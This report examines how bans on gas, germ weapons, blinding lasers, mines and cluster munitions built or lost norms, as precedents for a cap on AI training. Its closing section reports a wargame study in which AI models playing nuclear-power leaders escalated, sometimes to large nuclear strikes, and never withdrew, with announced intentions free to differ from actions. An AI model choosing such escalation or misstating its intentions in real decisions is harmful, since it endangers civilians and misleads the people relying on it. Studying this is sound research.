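The point about preparation is plausible, but the argument as a whole is hard to test because almost any rival explanation can be reinterpreted as support for the norm. Price and Tannenwald admit that they did not study weapons that never acquired a taboo, which would have been a useful comparison. In a statistical study, Kovačević, Afrimadona and Claar concluded that a norm explains the decline of gas in wars between states better than deterrence does, but *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, a published reply, disputes their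 data and their treatment of other explanations.

Whatever the cause, people later cited the fact that gas had not been used as a reason not to use it. At a US Senate hearing in 1990 on Iraq's chemical attacks, someone remarked that even Hitler had not used gas, though nobody in the room knew why. Restraint that began as fear or poor planning can strengthen a norm once people forget the original reasons. States might similarly stay below a training cap for years because they lack chips, and later governments might take that record as proof that responsible countries do not attempt larger runs.

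### From using gas to owning it

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which took effect in 1997, finally banned development, production and possession. Members must declare their weapons, destroy them and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention now has 193 members, and they have destroyed every stockpile they declared.

The convention also defines the weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and amounts that fit that use. Chlorine is legal for purifying water but illegal in a bomb. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. Under this definition, Germany's argument about cylinders would have failed. A cap on AI training is not this broad by itself, and inspectors would find it much harder to judge what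 an AI model is for than what is inside a shell.

Several Arab states resisted the convention, arguing that they should not have to give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. Price and Tannenwald point out that these governments did not defend the use of gas. They objected that the rules did not cover other weapons of mass destruction, which amounted to a demand for a wider prohibition.

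The convention came 94 years after the 1899 declaration, and the taboo's growth depended on a world war, an exaggerated publicity campaign and Hughes's decision to overrule his experts. The declaration made that growth easier, but nobody could have predicted it from the text. A cap on AI training might need to build wider norms within a few years.

### Is a norm alive if governments break it?

Iraq used gas against Iran and against its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. It admitted nothing until 1988, the last year of the war, and even then its leaders said they supported the general rule against gas and were defending their territory. Germany in 1915 and Senator Reed in the 1920s had openly presented gas as humane, but neither Italy in the 1930s nor Iraq tried to do so. Any one denial might reflect only fear of punishment, but this change over decades in what governments were willing to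 say is good evidence that a norm had developed.

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the US government's count. Both sides in the Syrian civil war denied responsibility. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that these denials and the widespread outcry were reinforcing the norm against chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention and handed over its declared weapons under threat of American air strikes and at the urging of its ally Russia.

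Price's verdict on public attitudes was reasonable, but the Syrian government kept using gas. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* summarizes later findings by UN and OPCW investigators that Syrian forces used sarin and chlorine in attacks that killed or injured thousands. OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Loses Chemical Weapons Watchdog Voting Rights After Poison Gas Findings* (2021), so fewer than half of the 193 members supported even this largely symbolic penalty. Syria's allies Russia and Iran voted against it.

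Inspectors missed part of Syria's chemical weapons program. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more. Newsday (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of hidden bombs and rockets only in May 2026, after rebels had overthrown the government and the new government had opened the sites. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights that July.

More recent accusations involve less deadly chemicals. A Ukrainian investigation concluded in November 2026 that a Russian drone had dropped tear gas on Ukrainian troops in September 2024, and OPCW laboratories confirmed the presence of tear gas in samples from the site. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot agent* reports that 34 countries and the European Union then called on Russia to stop. Quell's *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (2026)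 reports that Ukraine counts 14,000 similar incidents during the war, about 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care. Russia has denied using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them.

Five European governments also concluded in February 2026 that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died in prison from epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) notes that Russia had blamed natural causes. Russian officials dismissed the finding as "necro-propaganda", according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026).

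The United States has concluded that Sudan's army used chemical weapons in 2024 and has imposed two rounds of sanctions. Sudan denies the charge, and American diplomats questioned whether it should stay on the OPCW's Executive Council, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). In November 2026, members chose Africa's next representatives on the council, and Sudan was not among them. Public evidence remains incomplete. Former OPCW officials who interviewed eight witnesses found credible signs of exposure to toxic chemicals but could not establish that weapons had caused it, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026).

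The norm may have affected which chemicals violators choose. allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs*, an interview with the researcher Anneleen van der Meer, explains that chlorine evaporates quickly in heat, which suits an army trying to avoid detection. Chlorine rarely kills, and tear gas is less lethal still. If fear of exposure leads armies to use these substances instead of nerve agents, the norm saves lives even when armies violate it. But chlorine is also cheap and easy to obtain, so the norm may have little to do with the choice.

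Condemnation of chemical attacks has come mainly from the accused governments' opponents, who lose little by speaking out. Washington had more to lose by condemning Iraq, which it favored over Iran, and Price says the Reagan administration largely played down Iraq's attacks. The best evidence for the norm is what Price describes as scores of wars in which a side with chemical weapons did not use them against an enemy that had none.

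The norm therefore survives, since no government defends using gas and most never use it, but it is weak against a government that is fighting for survival or has a powerful protector. Britain's November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, said that the norm was under more pressure than at any time since states signed the convention. Britain is a leading supporter of Ukraine and has reasons to stress the danger, but if repeated violations bring no serious penalties, other armies could well conclude that tear gas and chlorine are tolerable.

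### A ban on development without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer precedent for a rule on AI development. It banned developing, making and storing germ weapons 21 years before states did the same for chemical weapons, but it had no inspection system. The United States had renounced its germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors.

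Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization created in the 1970s that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

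The norm held in public throughout. Soviet diplomats never claimed a right to germ weapons, and after the program was exposed, Yeltsin ordered an end to it and did not try to justify it. Yet the norm had failed to stop the Soviet Union, one of its official sponsors, from running the largest germ weapons program in history. Public agreement showed what governments thought they could defend, but it was almost no guide to what they were doing.

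Secrecy is a greater problem for a rule on development than for a rule on use. An army that uses gas leaves casualties, and its enemy can collect samples from the trench. But a laboratory that breaks the rules can look the same from outside as one that obeys them, and people can't shame a government for work they don't know about. The world got an early sign of the Soviet program only because of an accident, which also showed that development can kill people before anyone decides to use a weapon.

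Suspicion can keep such a program going. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later recalled believing that the Americans had a secret program too. Without inspections, he had no good way to learn otherwise.

Large AI projects are in some ways easier to find than germ laboratories because of the chips and power they need. But they may need far fewer people, which could make them easier to keep secret. The Soviet Union kept a germ weapons program with tens of thousands of workers mostly secret for more than 15 years.

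A norm that works only in public would still restrain companies more than military or intelligence agencies. A company that secretly trained a forbidden model could not advertise it, and would struggle to sell access without raising questions about its origin. A military or intelligence agency needs no customers, so disapproval would affect it only if an insider like Pasechnik decided to talk.

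## Do weapon bans affect states outside them, and do they last?

Almost every state has joined the chemical and biological weapons conventions, so they offer little evidence of whether a ban influences states outside it. Later bans on single types of weapon (blinding lasers, anti-personnel land mines and cluster munitions) are a better test. The United States, Russia and China never joined the bans on mines and cluster munitions, and since 2025 five European countries have left one or both of them.

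### Blinding lasers

By 1995 portable lasers that could permanently blind a soldier were close to mass production. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* describes a "laser disturber" that the Chinese company Norinco exhibited at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring and advertised as able to injure eyesight. The US Army had the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device that it said could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. On August 31 the US government approved a contract for 50 prototypes.

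Six weeks later, on October 13, states adopted a protocol against such weapons. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty to which states add rules for particular weapons. More recently, they have discussed autonomous weapons under it. States that join the protocol may not use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, or transfer them to anyone. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. That wording closes a loophole claimed by Germany's official historians, who argued that the country's early gas shells were allowed because spreading gas was not their "sole object."

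The protocol also doesn't forbid states from developing or making the lasers. Just Security, a legal website, explains that the protocol protects only the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. It permits blinding as a side effect of legitimate laser use, including attacks on optical equipment, so a soldier looking through binoculars has little protection. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls the result "morally bizarre", because an army may use a laser to kill people but not to blind them.

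Still, Crootof found that no member had violated the ban on blinding lasers and that no state had used one in war. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* suggests that stigma may have restrained even states outside the protocol. Or armies may simply have had little use for the weapon.

The US Army evidently wanted this weapon. Armies do waste money, but the American record still counts against the idea that the weapon was simply useless. The day after the government approved the prototypes, Defense Secretary William Perry announced a policy against lasers designed to blind permanently. On October 12 the Pentagon canceled the rifle-mounted system, on which the Army had already spent $23 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* puts the expected cost of the whole program at $250 million.

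The weapon's official purpose was to disrupt enemy optics, which the protocol allows. *Optical warfare*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that John Gresham, an Army manager, complained that public stigma had ended the program even though the weapon was "never intended" for use against people. If he was right, disapproval had spread to a weapon the protocol left legal, which is one sign of a wider norm. But Gresham had an interest in making his program look misunderstood, and it is hard to call a device harmless to people when it can burn out a retina.

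The Pentagon acted a day before states adopted the protocol, so the protocol didn't cause the cancellation by itself. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross were campaigning for both the protocol and the cancellation. The Red Cross used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, a clear case of grafting a new prohibition onto an old one. But the negotiations probably mattered too, since Perry's spokesman said Perry wanted the United States to take a lead.

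Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American tactical laser programs, all of which it thought could blind people. Human Rights Watch (1998) later reported that the Pentagon had canceled several programs but was apparently modifying others as "dazzlers", which blind only temporarily.

Crootof thinks substitutes like these explain why the ban succeeded. She lists conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to work, based on her own research and a similar study by Sean Watts. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, if people understand its effects, if armies have not yet adopted it, and if others can identify violations. Governments also had a selfish reason to agree. The Red Cross said a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts it convened in 1991 expected rich countries to keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. Large AI training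 runs meet few of Crootof's conditions. Companies already depend on them, nobody has an equally good substitute, and their dangers are still in dispute.

The negotiators also tried to keep the ban from widening. The United States agreed on condition that it could keep using lasers for targeting, measuring range and countering optical devices. Sweden and Japan asked for similar assurances. *Precedent for Preemption* presents the result as a success because armies went on developing lasers for other purposes. But this complicates the hope that a narrow agreement will produce a wider norm. Some governments sign a narrow rule because they trust it to stay narrow, and they might refuse if its supporters said they expected it to spread.

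### Land mines outside the treaty

On December 3 and 4, 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. They must also clear their minefields. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* counts 35 states outside the treaty, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States.

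Exports of anti-personnel mines changed the most. The United States, Russia, China and several other non-members suspended or restricted them, and the open trade almost disappeared. The number of producers also fell, from more than 50 countries to about a dozen by the early 2020s, counting those that only kept the option open. Most of the countries that stopped had joined the treaty, so their decisions are not evidence that it affected outsiders.

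The United States suspended mine exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty could not have caused the suspension. Von Stein found the same timing problem in her data on payment restrictions. Pressure from campaigners continued to shape American policy after 1997, as Bower's study shows, but the changes were easy to undo. President Obama's limits of 2014 lasted until the first Trump administration dropped them in 2020. President Biden restored them in 2022, then sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. The second Trump administration reversed the limits again in 2025. The policy would depend less on who is president if American officials had internalized the norm.

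Researchers have since found signs that American forces scattered mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Images show anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't cover. But the GATOR system involved normally also carries antipersonnel mines, which the treaty bans, so the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor* lists the United States only as a possible user of antipersonnel mines.

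The *Monitor* also reports new use by Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. Even if the United States belongs on that list, 30 of the 35 non-members are not on it. This is weak evidence of restraint, because most of those 30 were not fighting a war in which they might have wanted mines. A fair test would compare non-members with members facing similar threats, but there are few such pairs.

Casualty figures are also a poor guide to the norm. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 percent more than the year before, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are both outside the treaty. New mines caused many of the casualties in Myanmar. In Syria, casualties rose because refugees returned to land that armies had contaminated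 years earlier, so some of them reflect what people thought acceptable then.

### Cluster munitions and the companies that make them

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs over a wide area. Many fail to explode and then act much like land mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025) reports that the convention had 111 members in 2025, far fewer than the mine treaty.

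For a time the convention seemed to affect businesses in countries that had not joined, including the United States, Singapore and Israel. Norway's state pension fund excluded the American company Textron from its investments in 2009 because it made these weapons. Singapore Technologies Engineering said in 2015 that it had stopped making them. Textron, the last American maker, announced in 2016 that it would stop too, and complained that the political climate made it hard to get foreign sales approved. In 2020 Israel said that its last known manufacturer had also stopped production.

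Weak demand helped persuade these companies to give up cluster munitions, but demand has since recovered. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to the German section of Handicap International (2026). Mines Action Canada lists 18 countries outside the convention that still make the weapons or reserve the right to, with evidence of new production in nine. Investors pressed companies to give up cluster munitions when these were a small part of their business. A training cap would require a leading AI company to give up most of its future products, so its investors would be far more likely to resist a cap than to demand one.

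American transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine strained the norm more directly. Russia had used the weapons there since 2022, and American officials had condemned it. Human Rights Watch (2025) records that the United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. None of the three countries was a member of the convention banning the weapons. The Biden administration called the decision difficult, blamed a shortage of ordinary artillery shells and obtained written promises that Ukraine would keep the weapons away from populated areas. Britain, Canada and Spain, which are American allies and members of the convention, publicly distanced themselves from the decision.

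The excuses and the allies' criticism are both signs of a norm, but when a government makes the same exception seven times in 15 months, it starts to look like regular policy. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions.

### The states that left

Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the cluster munitions convention, and its withdrawal took effect on March 6, 2025. The ICRC noted that other members had urged it to reconsider, and at least 47 countries condemned the exit. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes it as the first withdrawal from any humanitarian arms control treaty.

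The mine treaty lost five members soon afterward, all of which border Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on December 27, 2025, Finland on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. They cited the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Lebanon joined in 2026, so the treaty had 162 members late in the year, four fewer than at its peak.

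Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that UN officials and many delegations criticized the departures. The criticism brought no serious penalty. Most of the countries that objected also want Finland and Poland to be able to defend themselves, and many are bound by NATO to help. The language could also be mild. A working paper for the cluster munitions convention's 2026 review conference credits the treaty with strengthening the global norm, but also describes a state "exercising its national sovereignty" (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

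Ukraine has stayed in the mine treaty while breaking it. On July 18, 2025, it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. It could not leave immediately, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only after the fighting ends. Canada and the UN reject the suspension, and the Swiss government decided in October 2025 to object formally, as Counter-IED Report notes. Members then concluded at a meeting that the treaty does not allow suspension and that Ukraine is still bound, according to TASS's *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments*. TASS is a Russian state agency with a motive to embarrass Ukraine, and Russia itself has used mines there on a vast scale. Canada's objection carries more weight because Canada supports Ukraine in the war.

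### Exceptions or a rejection?

The five departing states mostly argued that their case was special. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving because Russia and Belarus had become more threatening, and promised to keep respecting humanitarian law and protecting civilians. They didn't call mines humane, whereas some American veterans had called gas humane in 1926. The five states also followed the treaty's exit procedure, including its six months' notice.

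Ukraine has gone further to avoid contradicting the norm. It maintained that it "has not made and does not produce" these mines, but *Landmine Monitor* found that Ukrainian groups were making them with 3D printers for drones to drop. Ukraine also claimed to have suspended the treaty, which was legally weak but implied that the rule would apply again after the war.

Governments' actions since leaving the treaty are harder to reconcile with a limited exception. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, and production may start at the end of 2026. Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies. Finland plans to start making a million mines in 2028. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* reports that Lithuania has discussed joint production with Poland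 and Ukraine. Factories need orders to stay open, and an export industry would give these governments a commercial reason to defend the weapon.

Critics also dispute the military case. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International told reporters in Warsaw that nobody had produced data showing that anti-personnel mines stopped Russian forces in Ukraine. He may be right, since those mines were only one part of wider defenses. If he is, the exits are a worse sign for the norm, because governments gave it up for a weapon of uncertain value.

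### Can norms collapse in a chain?

A norm cascade can run in reverse. Williams and Horschig, in *House of Cards?*, a 2024 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, applied this idea to the norms against the use, testing and spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that these norms support one another, so a serious breach of one could weaken the others. For example, a state that acquires nuclear weapons usually wants to test them. They found all three norms strong but under pressure, with the norm against testing the weakest.

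Williams and Horschig judged each norm on four indicators, to which they gave equal weight:

- how widely states and the public accept it, for instance by ratifying treaties
- how strongly others respond to violations
- how far states comply
- whether governments and institutions have built it into their laws and procedures.

A norm can do well on some of these and fail on others. The mine treaty has kept about 97 percent of its peak membership, but the response to violations has been weak. Uppsala University (2026) cites research suggesting that norms decay when they are openly challenged and enforcement is lacking, and the mine treaty now faces both problems.

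*House of Cards?* is mainly a warning, because no nuclear norm had collapsed when it was published. The treaty exits show what the start of a reverse cascade might look like. Campaigners at the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) blamed Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions convention for encouraging the exits from the mine treaty, and warned of a wider "domino effect".

The order of events fits that account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which Russia's invasion of Ukraine frightened all five countries at once. Lithuania was the only one of the five that could have left the cluster munitions convention, because the other four had never joined it. If each exit were causing the next, departures should by now have spread to countries that Russia does not threaten, and they haven't. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the mine treaty. The most likely explanation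 seems to be a mixture, in which fear of Russia gave the five governments their motive and leaving at about the same time let them share the criticism.

This agrees with another finding of *House of Cards?*, that states judge norms largely by the threats around them. When India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Pakistan tested its own within weeks. Russia never accepted the ban on mines or the ban on cluster munitions, and its neighbors were the first to abandon either. They gave up little by being members while an invasion seemed unlikely. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the mine treaty was shallow for Poland when it ratified in 2012 and had become deep by 2025, although the text had not changed. Poland's years of easy compliance were very little evidence of what it would do once compliance became difficult.

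The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined the laser protocol, and no member has left it. The ban may have lasted because rivals accepted it, but blinding lasers were also much easier to give up than mines, so comparing the laser and mine bans can't separate the two explanations.

The mine treaty did have one lasting physical effect. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015, and it does not expect to start producing new ones until 2028, about three years after deciding to leave the treaty. A country that withdrew from a cap on AI training might not face such a delay if its chips still worked.

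## What do experiments and statistics say about treaties and norms?

The history of weapons bans can be explained in several ways, because governments that sign a treaty usually differ in many other ways from those that refuse. A survey experiment avoids this problem by giving randomly chosen groups of people slightly different versions of a story. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their answers must come from what the researchers changed. Political scientists have used this method to test how firmly people hold the nuclear taboo and whether hearing about a law changes their minds. They have to rely on statistics to study how governments behave, because nobody can assign governments to treaties at random.

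### Would Americans approve a nuclear strike?

In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment about an imaginary al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory. American respondents read that the United States could destroy it with either conventional or nuclear weapons, and that both would kill the same number of civilians. When respondents were told that the two strikes were equally likely to work, about 19 percent preferred the nuclear one. When they were told that the nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of working and the conventional one 45 percent, about half did. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025), a review of research on why governments have not used nuclear weapons, quotes the three researchers' conclusion that norms "create only weak constraints on behavior".

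Most respondents avoided nuclear weapons when they had nothing to gain from them. But a taboo is supposed to hold even when people would gain by breaking it, and for many respondents it did not.

Sagan and Valentino then designed a harsher test, described in Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran attacked a US warship and Congress declared war. In a choice resembling Truman's in 1945, the president could either send troops to march on Tehran or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to force a surrender. The invasion would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, and in one version the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Sagan and Valentino report in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* that 56 percent preferred the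 nuclear strike.

Another group read about a conventional air attack that would also kill 100,000 civilians, and 67 percent preferred it to the invasion. Since the deaths were the same, the gap of 11 percentage points is an estimate of how much people objected to nuclear weapons as such. That objection was far too weak to produce a majority against the bomb.

In the most extreme version, the bomb would kill two million civilians, and about 60 percent of respondents said they would approve of the strike. Approval is a weaker test than preference, because people often support a wartime president whose decision they would not have made. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public considers nuclear use unthinkable. Most supporters of the strike said the Iranian people were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government.

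The story also gave respondents very few options. In another version, the United States could accept a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power. Adding this option removed the majority for the nuclear strike. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defense and foreign policy, 41.1 percent of respondents chose the deal and 40.3 percent still preferred the strike.

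### What happens when people think about the law?

*The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020) repeated a central question from the Iran experiment but changed how it was asked. UMass Amherst reports that when respondents could answer in their own words, most rejected both the invasion and the attack on the city. They suggested negotiation, withdrawal or air strikes on military targets, and many did not believe their country would attack a city full of civilians.

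About 80 percent of the survey's respondents agreed at least somewhat that attacking civilians is always wrong. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports that 45 percent of those who knew that targeting civilians is illegal chose to strike the city, compared with 72 percent of those who did not know.

That 27-point gap does not measure the effect of the law, because people who know the Geneva Conventions may also differ from others in education, politics or sympathy for foreigners. The study's more convincing evidence is that respondents who had to think about law and ethics before answering the question about the city were much less likely to approve the strike, whatever they knew or believed beforehand. Montgomery summarized this as "norms matter when they are invoked".

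The effect can also go in the opposite direction. In a companion article, *Breaking Bad*, Carpenter and Montgomery found that people were much more likely to call the bombing of civilians legal after spending a few minutes on the Iran scenario, which presented this war crime as a reasonable option. If opinions are this easy to change, a single survey is a poor guide to how deeply people hold a norm.

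Arguments in a real crisis would also meet opposition, so Sagan and Valentino ran a 2025 experiment that paired arguments for nuclear use with arguments against it. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes the results. Counterarguments largely canceled the effect of most messages. The exception was a warning that American nuclear use could encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons later against the United States or its allies. It still reduced support for nuclear use after respondents had read the reply. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

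Sagan has long argued that fear of setting a precedent explains nuclear non-use better than a taboo does, and this result supports him about public opinion. For AI, it suggests that "if we train such a system, China will too" might persuade more Americans than "training such a system is wrong". The first argument could win support for a training cap, but it would be much weaker once people believed that China was already training such a system.

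### Do people object to the weapon or to the deaths?

Schelling thought that arms agreements help by marking out a class of weapons that everyone treats as special. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* summarizes a relevant experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin. They showed Americans pairs of military strikes that differed at random in the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. With enough comparisons, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters when the others stay the same.

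Respondents would accept a lower chance of success to reduce civilian deaths. But they also judged weapons by category, preferring cyberattacks, then conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. They often chose a more acceptable type of weapon over one that would have worked better or killed fewer people.

Cluster munitions ranked below other conventional weapons even though the United States has never joined the ban on them. The treaty may have influenced the American public anyway. The ranking could equally reflect photographs of injured children, or an intuition about small bombs scattered over a wide area that people would have had without a treaty.

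Goddard and Larkin cite a Russian survey by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco in which respondents refused to support even a demonstration nuclear explosion in an unpopulated area. No one would have died, so people were objecting to the weapon itself. The public therefore does have an aversion to nuclear weapons, and the Iran experiment mostly shows how much that aversion weakens when American soldiers' lives are at stake.

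Norms also depend on people disapproving of what others do. An article in Lawfare, a legal website, reports experiments in the United States and India that varied which country carried out a nuclear strike. Between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use by foreign countries, and support was no lower for a strike by an ally or partner than for one by their own government. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation may have played little part. A government that broke the nuclear taboo by striking a non-nuclear enemy might face less anger from people in friendly countries than Tannenwald's account implies.

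### Does public opinion reach the people who decide?

American national security specialists are considerably more reluctant to support nuclear use than the general public, as are members of the public who know or care a lot about the subject. Ordinary citizens do not order nuclear strikes and would not decide whether to build a superintelligent AI, so polling them could badly underestimate the restraint of the people who would make those decisions.

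Public attitudes do influence officials, though. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarizes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees. Participants read about hypothetical nuclear crises in which the researchers varied how much of the public favored a strike. When public support was high, participants were significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a non-nuclear country. They also revised their beliefs about whether national leaders would order a strike.

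If lower public support has the opposite effect, a treaty that changed public attitudes could make officials more cautious. But participants in the experiment were told what the public thought. In a real crisis, officials might have no poll to consult, or might expect the public to rally behind whatever they decided.

### Does a treaty change what people accept?

*International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (Wallace, 2013) tested whether learning about a law changes people's attitudes, whereas the nuclear surveys mostly measure existing attitudes. Experiments in two national surveys of Americans told some respondents about an international agreement against torture. Mentioning the legal commitment reduced support for torture, most strongly where the pressure to use torture was highest.

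Wallace also varied the design of the agreement. Whether the rule was formally binding made little difference. People responded more to precise rules and to agreements that gave enforcement to a third party. The effects differed by respondents' political ideology.

These results are fairly encouraging for a training cap, which would be precise and, in the MIRI draft, subject to international inspection. They also suggest that diplomats may not need to insist on a binding treaty if a political declaration with a clear numerical limit and credible inspectors is easier to get. However, torture is a much easier case because most people already have strong feelings about it, while almost nobody has feelings about a training limit of 10^24 FLOP. The agreement also concerned the same act that respondents were judging. To demonstrate a wider norm, an experiment would have to show that a rule against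 torture made people less willing to accept another form of cruelty that the rule left legal.

Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, come closer to this question because they measured opinions of a treaty separately from opinions of the weapons. The US government opposes the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the researchers tested whether the government's arguments could turn a sympathetic public against the treaty. They surveyed 1,219 Americans. A control group read no argument against the treaty, and the other groups each read one of four messages. Three gave official reasons for opposing the treaty, and the fourth described opinion in a social group.

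Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis, found no coding errors that affected its conclusions, and added separate results for women and men. Among people shown no message, 72 percent of women and 58 percent of men supported joining the treaty. The table shows how far each message changed support, in percentage points.

| Message | Everyone | Women | Men |
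|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty is weakly verified and enforced | −19.1 | −21.9 | −17.1 |
| The country needs nuclear weapons for protection | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| A social group opposes the treaty | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |
| The treaty would undermine the norms of the Nonproliferation Treaty | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |

The smaller estimates are uncertain. The effect of −8.4 points has a standard error of about 4.4, so the true effect could be from almost zero to about −17 points. Daarstad and colleagues say the same message made men more likely to support the treaty, but an increase of 2.9 points with a standard error of 4.6 could easily be due to chance.

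The official messages still did considerable damage, and the complaint about weak verification did the most. An American administration that wanted to leave an agreement capping AI training could make the same complaint, since inspectors would have trouble finding small secret runs.

Yet none of the messages had much effect on how people felt about nuclear weapons themselves, even when they turned respondents against the treaty. This suggests that a norm might survive the collapse of an agreement, but also that a successful campaign for a treaty might not change wider attitudes. However, a single message is much weaker than years of living under a treaty.

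Researchers could test a cap on training compute in a similar way. One group would read that the major powers had agreed to a cap, a second would read that they had discussed one but failed to agree, and a third would read only about the dangers that prompted the talks. Everyone would judge a company that built a dangerous system using less compute than the cap allowed. If the first group condemned the company more than the others did, the agreement would have increased disapproval of an act it did not cover. If it condemned the company less, the cap would have made the company's conduct seem more acceptable.

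### Nuclear crises with AI models as players

A 2025 survey experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), found that nuclear threats may be more credible when they rely on automated systems, because a human has less chance to back down. This is a problem for a norm of human control, since a government might gain by visibly giving up some control.

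In his own study, Payne had AI models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and announced an intention that didn't have to match the action. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only the side whose action it had changed.

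Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo was "no impediment" to escalation. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under severe pressure, though some reduced their level of violence. Behavior depended heavily on the setting. One model was passive in open-ended crises but was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when a deadline threatened it with defeat.

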